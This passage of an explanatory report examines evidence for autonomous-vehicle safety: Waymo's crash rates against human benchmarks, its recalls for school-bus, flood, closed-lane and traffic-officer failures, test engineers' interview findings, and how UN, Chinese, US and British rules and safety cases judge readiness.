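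The IIHS and Waymo comparisons differ more in individual cities. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, is in San Francisco. The studies count different outcomes over different periods, and Waymo's weighting by location may explain part of the gap. Waymo's injury rate varies less between cities (from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles) than the human benchmark does (from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco), so the percentage for a single city depends heavily on its benchmark.

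Another criticism is that about half of the driverless cars that crash are empty, while a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt. Jang examined crashes from all US operators between 2021 and 2024 and found an injury in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes.

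If all of Waymo's cars had carried passengers and injuries had risen in the same proportion, its reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 72% instead of 82%. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside its cars, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer because the reduction in crashes that inflate airbags is also 82%.

The smallest improvement is in front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo had 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. In most of these, another driver probably hit the robotaxi. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, while for human-driven cars the two were equally common. But a car that brakes abruptly may cause others to hit it. Jang saw no sign of this, since driverless cars were not unusually likely to be stationary when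 struck. That doesn't rule out abrupt braking as a cause, because a car that has just braked hard may still be moving.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that happens now, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In a stricter comparison, a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers of recent car models. These results do not show how Waymo compares with a consistently careful driver.

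IIHS and Jang analysed the data independently but relied on crash reports written by the operators. Jang used a language model to classify the written descriptions. In 26 crashes, the report's contact-point data indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to how operators describe their crashes. The rear-end estimate avoids this problem by using the contact data.

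### What a large fleet changes

RAND's 2016 study calculated that 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet needs about 16 months. The statistical argument is unchanged, but driving that far is now practical for a company of this size. RAND calculated that estimating an injury rate to within 20% would take 125 million miles, and Waymo has driven more than twice that distance.

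Deaths are still too rare for a statistically significant comparison over the distance Waymo has driven, so Waymo doesn't report them separately. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would have a 5.2% chance of causing none over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is lower. The fleet would need to drive for more than 40 years before a death rate near the human one could be estimated to within 20%.

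Showing only that the death rate is lower than the human rate could be much quicker if the difference is large. If the true rate is 80% lower, a test that allows up to two deaths in 578 million miles would succeed 87% of the time. Waymo's fleet could reach that distance around the end of 2027, but a fair test would need a human death rate for the streets Waymo uses and a limit on deaths set in advance.

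The same arithmetic applies to software updates. If a release runs on the whole fleet for four weeks, Waymo should expect about 11 injury crashes at its current rate. If the release doubled that rate, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the change about 85% of the time. Serious-injury crashes are too rare to use this way, since the fleet has only about one every five months.

Several other comparisons are still weak. Waymo's cars have driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and its main cities get little snow. RAND's conclusion about testing before release still holds, since all these miles were driven after release.

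### What other operators disclose

Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi company to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily. Without mileage, outsiders can't tell whether a fleet's crashes are increasing because it is driving worse or because it is growing. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo's cars tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

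California collects mileage from companies that test there. According to a California State Assembly document, permit holders together drove about 4.2 million driverless test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo's fleet now drives about that far in a week. Human drivers would be expected to have only about one serious-injury crash over that distance, so the smaller operators could not yet show that they have fewer, even if they disclosed all their data.

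Jang's method doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. These results help show where driverless cars do relatively well, but not how often they crash, since the mix would stay the same if every type of crash doubled.

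The reports are also inconsistent. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator, while the former robotaxi company Cruise entered "Remote". Selecting only "None" would return 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined. Tow-truck records are misleading too, because companies may tow a lightly damaged robotaxi that can't restart by itself. Jang found that only the automated car was towed after 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle was towed after 159.

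### Three collisions with pedestrians

The best-known early failures were single collisions. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

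In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but not when someone is under the car. Cruise lost its state permits to carry passengers and to test without a human operator.

Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is harder to judge. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school and suffered minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and its model-based estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph.

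That comparison helps assess the car's reaction, but it assumes the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school with children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA's investigation covers this wider question, including how the car should behave in school zones.

### School buses

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall, even if it can fix the defect with a software update and keep the cars in service. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 after two minor collisions, and another 1,212 in May 2025 after cars hit gates and chains (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes*, 2025). Recall filings describe the defect, the remedy and the events that led to the recall. They don't list the tests run before release, so readers can't tell from them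 whether Waymo had no test for a situation or had one that the software passed.

The December 2025 recall concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software had a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as being in its way and moved the car off.

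The situation was foreseeable, since stopping for school buses is a basic traffic rule. The software had a version of this requirement, because the cars slowed or stopped at first. But a new prediction method made a second requirement, not to obstruct the bus, override the first. Engineers could easily have missed this if they assumed that the new method would affect only its own part of the system.

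Waymo found in October that its cars were ignoring stopped school buses, and it finished updating its 3,067 vehicles by 17 November. It linked 12 citations but no collisions to the defect. The August release can't have caused every violation, because Atlanta's school district traced its six cases back as far as May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025).

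BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district counted at least five school bus violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. By late January 2026, Austin's total had risen from 19 to 23 and Atlanta's from six to nine. In November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under investigation happened after the remedy was in place.

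Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because schools are closed for much of the summer and a citation normally requires a camera or a witness. Knowing how many school buses the cars met, and how many they passed illegally, would be more informative.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio.

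In this case, the car detected the flooding but responded wrongly. Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on higher-speed roads. The company knew that floods could occur, since its demonstrations of the Waymo World Model two months earlier included a flooded cul-de-sac. The demonstration doesn't show whether Waymo had tested flooding on a faster road, or whether a written requirement covered stopping there.

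Waymo first changed the operating domain instead of the driving software. On the day of the incident, it used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent remedy.

Avoiding a hazard can be effective only if the company can predict where the hazard will be. In May, Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Those streets may have been slower ones that the April restrictions didn't cover, but either way, the restrictions had not solved the wider problem of cars entering flooded streets.

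### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had early warning of trouble with road closures in April 2024, when one of its cars pulled into a coned-off area on a San Francisco freeway ramp and five more followed, along with some human drivers. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that the road was clear within 30 minutes.

Two years later, the cars entered active freeway roadworks. The table draws on Waymo's 2 July filing on its June recall (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) and on accounts of the November filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

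| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
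| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo records eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo introduces a new restriction to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 10 and 11 November | Waymo adds further restrictions, and California bars its driverless cars from freeways |

Roadworks are a foreseeable part of freeway driving, and some of these closures were planned in advance. Staying out of a closed lane is an ordinary traffic rule. Waymo's July filing gives two possible causes: the car failed to recognise the roadworks, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A rule against entering closed lanes does not solve either problem, because the software still has to interpret a line of cones and put the rule ahead of competing goals.

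Waymo meant its June software to improve both recognition and priorities, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. The restriction of 6 November failed within three days. Waymo recorded 13 entries over about five weeks in the spring and 11 over about six weeks in the autumn. Its fleet had grown between the two periods, and it has not published how many closures its cars encountered, so these counts can't show whether the June update reduced the failure rate.

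California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. It cited three that entered roadworks near Burlingame on 5 November and one that tried to get past police vehicles slowing traffic in San Francisco the next day. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states and, on 19 November, filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents, and was still working on a permanent remedy.

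### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed a second recall for the same 4,488 vehicles on the same day. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand had signalled one of its cars to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

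This was foreseeable too, because traffic crossing a junction will often pass between a waiting car and the officer. The car recognised the signal and obeyed it at first, but not for long enough. A requirement to "stop when an officer signals" does not specify how long the car must wait. A better requirement would be for the car to wait until the officer signals it to go, even if the officer disappears from view. A test would also have to hide the officer for long enough to expose the fault.

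Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November and has identified no other collision with this cause. A month is too short to judge the fix, because the cars rarely meet an officer directing traffic and even more rarely lose sight of one.

### A low crash rate with a repeated failure

These failures are consistent with Waymo's crash statistics because a rare situation adds little to the overall crash rate even if the car handles it badly.

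Suppose the fleet drives four million miles and has 2.7 injury crashes a week. Each week it also meets 100 closed freeway lanes and enters five of them, and one entry in 100 injures someone. These entries would add one injury crash every 20 weeks, raising the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. The rate would still be 82% below the human benchmark, even though the cars enter one closed lane in 20 and endanger the people working there.

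Waymo's published comparison would not include even that small increase, because it leaves out freeways. It also counts only crashes, so a car can repeatedly pass school buses illegally without affecting the injury rate, as long as it hits no one. Waymo or the authorities learned of such cases from fleet monitoring, cameras on buses and police citations.

A test that samples ordinary situations can also miss a rare failure. Waymo's safety chief said that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 2,000, the 12 citations over about eight weeks correspond to about one violation per 1,300 encounters. At that rate, a tester who sampled 100 encounters at random would have a 7% chance of seeing a violation. A scenario that reproduced the conditions in which the software classified the car as blocking the bus might expose the fault in a few runs.

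Mistakes by a driverless fleet are also more closely linked than those of separate human drivers, because many cars run the same software. Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals by assuming that crashes occur independently. If crashes clustered in the same way, the intervals would be too narrow. A single night's road closure could then lead to several serious crashes in a fleet that had only three in 271.3 million miles.

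## What test engineers and regulators accept as enough evidence

Researchers have to interview test engineers to learn how companies decide that a system is ready, because recall filings do not list the tests a release passed. Those interviewed so far rely partly on judgement. The newest rules for automated vehicles also leave much of the decision to judgement, but they require manufacturers to write down their reasons.

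### Nine engineers at nine companies

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with nine people who develop or test self-driving systems. They work at nine different companies, in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium.

Eight of the nine described testing that starts in simulation and then adds real parts, first the car's computers and then the whole vehicle. Simulation lets engineers run many scenarios, including dangerous ones. A test track adds real sensors and brakes, and public roads add situations nobody thought to simulate. Engineers often go back a stage. One said a model can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the car's computer, so they have to repeat the simulations.

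The interviewees decide when to stop testing in several ways. Some compare the results with requirements set before testing began, or with a coverage measure. Two said they rely partly on experience when the boundary is unclear, and two said that time and resources affect how much they test. Two also said they wait until the cars have driven far enough and still behave as expected, and one of these two releases software in phases, each with a mileage target.

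Meeting a mileage target can show that frequent problems have stopped, but it shows little about serious crashes. A million miles without a serious-injury crash supports only an upper limit of three such crashes per million miles, about 14 times the human benchmark in Waymo's comparison.

### Thirteen challenges

Song and colleagues grouped the difficulties that the engineers described into four areas:

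| Area | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Incomplete coverage; unrealistic generated scenarios; databases less varied than real traffic |
| Realism | Differences between simulation and reality; testing perception; differences between development and deployed software |
| Running the tests | Unstable systems; failures that engineers cannot reproduce; getting logs out of cars; limited time and equipment |
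| Deciding | No clear definition of "safe enough"; weak safety arguments for learned systems; no comparable public benchmarks |

The engineers had partial remedies for some of these problems, such as adding scenarios from road data. They had no generally effective way to reproduce intermittent failures, define "safe enough" or argue that a learned system is safe. None reported an established way to tell when scenario coverage is sufficient.

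*From Research to Practice* (2026), which reviewed published methods with practitioners, found only one study on the completeness of testing. The practitioners thought it highly relevant, but still asked how much coverage to aim for, how much was achievable in practice and how to measure it.

Earlier studies had already reported these problems, including scenario coverage and the realism of simulation. *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017) collected testing challenges from focus groups in Sweden and interviews in five countries. In 2022, Beringhoff and colleagues listed 31 challenges from interviews with experts in industry and research, and Lou and colleagues combined interviews with questionnaires and a literature review to compare research with what companies needed. Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) asked 13 people at seven companies in Sweden how they find critical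 scenarios, and recommended combining several methods. A drop in the number of challenges from one study to another doesn't show progress, because the number depends on how researchers group the answers.

### What interviews cannot show

Seven of the nine interviewees in the 2026 study were existing contacts of the researchers or people they knew from earlier projects. None was based in the United States, where Waymo operates its driverless fleet. Even if the nine companies had been a random sample, finding that none had a coverage method would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as 28% of companies having one. The later interviews produced few new themes, but this may be partly because the interviewees were so similar.

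The researchers also relied on interviews and did not watch any testing or inspect test records, so they could not check whether a company follows the process its engineer described. Interviews also cannot show which process works best. To find that out, researchers would have to compare companies' test results and release decisions with what the cars later did on the road.

### Four sets of rules

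Rules show more formally what authorities accept. Most of the rules below apply to Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and to Level 4 systems, which need no human driver within their operating domain.

| | Tests before release | Safety case | Simulation | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Manufacturer's own, plus confirmatory tests chosen by an assessor | Required | Accepted if the tool is credible | Required |
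| China | Manufacturer's own, plus third-party tests under national standards | Required, as an audited safety file | Required, under a national standard | Manufacturer responsible after sale; event-reporting standard in preparation |
| United States (federal) | None specific to automated driving | Voluntary | No specific rule | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| Britain | Not listed in the 2024 act | Expected for trials | Not specified in the act | Required by the act |

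### The United Nations rules

The UN's vehicle forum completed two versions of its rules in June 2026. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries can turn into national law. The United States, China, the EU, Britain and Japan voted to establish it on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online collection of UN vehicle documents. UN Regulation No. 185 is the binding version, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

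Regulation 185 is not yet in force, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put its expected entry into force about a month away. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

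Both versions of the rules require the manufacturer to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must support this claim with a safety case, and authorities check that its scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair said the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

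School buses, floods and closed lanes are all foreseeable, so under these rules an assessor could have asked Waymo for evidence about each. An assessor can notice that a particular scenario is missing, but has no established way to confirm that every relevant scenario has been included. The interviewed engineers lacked such a method, and the rules do not provide one.

The assessor also runs some confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission explanation of the draft, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the scenarios are chosen based on the operating domain and the claims in the safety case, and the assessor may run them in simulation. Such tests can expose a false claim, but they are weak evidence of a low failure rate. A car that passed 20 randomly chosen tests might still fail up to 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

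The comparison with a human driver is flexible too. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would let manufacturers use either a model of a reference driver or a description of careful behaviour. The choice could change the judgement in cases like the Santa Monica collision, because a description of careful behaviour might also cover the car's speed before the child appeared.

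Governments are already discussing amendments. In documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain points out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has suggested auditing how companies manage their AI development instead of re-approving each model update. That would suit companies that update often, but a well-run process is only indirect evidence that a particular update is safe. Seven members, including the United States and China, submitted a plan in November to produce final draft amendments by January 2029.

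### China's mandatory standard

China published the safety standard GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not automated parking. Manufacturers must test these systems in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

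China's first mandatory standard for L3 and L4 automated driving systems resembles the UN template but is more prescriptive. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from SESEC, a project that monitors Chinese standards for European industry, describes three checks: a review of the company, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests of the system. The standard also sets requirements for particular scenarios, including some specific to Chinese traffic.

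Common tests make it easier to compare manufacturers. One of the interviewed engineers said the industry rarely allows such comparisons. Developers can also tune their systems to common tests, because they know them in advance. Sifakis told Xiao that he prefers China's approach to the American one, in which manufacturers publish their own statistics. But he also considers a theory of coverage necessary, and passing compliance tests doesn't provide one.

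*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a reference list compiled with the help of language models, describes two further proposals. One is a mandatory test of whether automated cars obey traffic rules, which could expose faults such as passing a stopped school bus, even if those faults rarely cause crashes. The other is non-binding guidance on testing end-to-end systems, open for comment until 10 December 2026.

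### The United States and Britain

The United States had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving systems as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA prescribes detailed tests for emergency braking, but none for driverless-car software. Most official evidence comes after release, from crash reports, investigations and recalls. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

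The evidence regulators accept may change. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries are expected to start incorporating all or part of an established template or explain in writing why they cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods. It is taking comments until July 2027.

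Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform. Under a government code of practice, organisations running trials should prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help Britain prepare for automated vehicles.

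### When a simulator counts as evidence

Authorities that accept simulated tests also have to assess the simulator. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's criteria for doing this for fully automated vehicles. A UN rule on driver assistance, published in EUR-Lex, has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of simulation tools. China's standard for simulation testing, GB/T 47025, took effect in January 2026 and also covers credibility.

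In a credibility assessment, the manufacturer explains what the simulator is for, checks that its software works correctly and compares its results with physical tests. The stated purpose matters because a simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans its path but not for testing how it detects pedestrians. The engineers in Song's study made the same distinction.

The comparison must also use the outcome that the safety claim is about. For example, Sim2Val's close match between real and simulated distances to other vehicles would be little help in estimating how often the car hits someone. A manufacturer that changes the driving software may have to repeat the comparison, because the new version may reach situations where the simulator is less accurate.

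### How a safety case combines evidence

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should contain. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. It requires developers to state their claims, support them with evidence, and address long lists of hazards and common mistakes. An independent assessor then reviews the case. The standard doesn't prescribe particular road tests or a minimum mileage.

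A much simplified case for a driverless car might have four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The car handles the known dangerous situations | Scenario tests in simulation | It fails between the tested values |
| The simulator predicts real outcomes in these situations | The same scenarios on a track | The track tests leave out the kind of failure that matters |
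| Other dangerous situations are rare | Logs of ordinary driving | The logs come from a city with different weather |
| The company will find and correct remaining faults | Fleet monitoring and past repairs | A repair does not work |

Evidence for one claim can't replace evidence for another. A million more simulated runs, for example, would not show that the simulator is accurate. Uncertainty also accumulates. If each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 80%.

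UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims still hold after release. Suppose a developer claims that its cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 of the closed freeway lanes they encounter. If the fleet then enters five out of 100 in a week, the claim is clearly false, even if nobody is hurt.

Indicators also need testing. A European Commission presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs reports a test of following distance and time to collision on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These results support monitoring both measures, but a learned system may have crashes that neither one predicts, such as driving into a flood.

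### A persuasive case with weak evidence

The main objection to safety cases is that a well-written argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. The developer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and has a reason to want approval. The reader may check that every claim cites a document without checking whether the document supports the claim.

Even an openly published safety case can contain such errors. SMIRK's developers overstated their coverage and counted two collisions as passes. Readers can't find either error from the summary of results, but they can find both in the individual runs, which the team also published.

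In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Prescribed tests have this problem too, because people can take a pass to show more than the test measured. A safety case at least gives the assessor a written claim to challenge, but this is useful only if the assessor is independent, can see the logs and failed runs, and looks for evidence against the claim. The interviewed engineers' difficulties with learned systems suggest that assessors will often have to decide without an agreed standard of proof.

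### Robots without a fixed task

Regulation 185 appears to have no equivalent for learned general-purpose robots. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, relies on assessing the risks of a particular application and on measures such as guards, emergency stops and force limits. This suits an arm that welds the same part all day, but is harder to apply to a robot that accepts any spoken instruction. An emergency stop can also create a hazard, because a walking robot may fall on someone when its power is cut.

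The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires independent assessment of certain machines in which a self-evolving, machine-learned component performs a safety function. A manufacturer could instead assign that function to a conventional emergency stop, much like Koopman's checker. A learned policy that controls how a robot hands someone a knife might then not need independent assessment under this rule.

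Robot developers could use UL 4600's method voluntarily, but they would need to define an operating domain and an acceptable level of risk. Road authorities can start from the human crash rate when setting acceptable risk, because they have records of both crashes and mileage. Household accident records include injuries but generally not how often people performed each task, so they can't be used to calculate a comparable rate for tasks such as handing someone a knife or lifting a pan of hot water.
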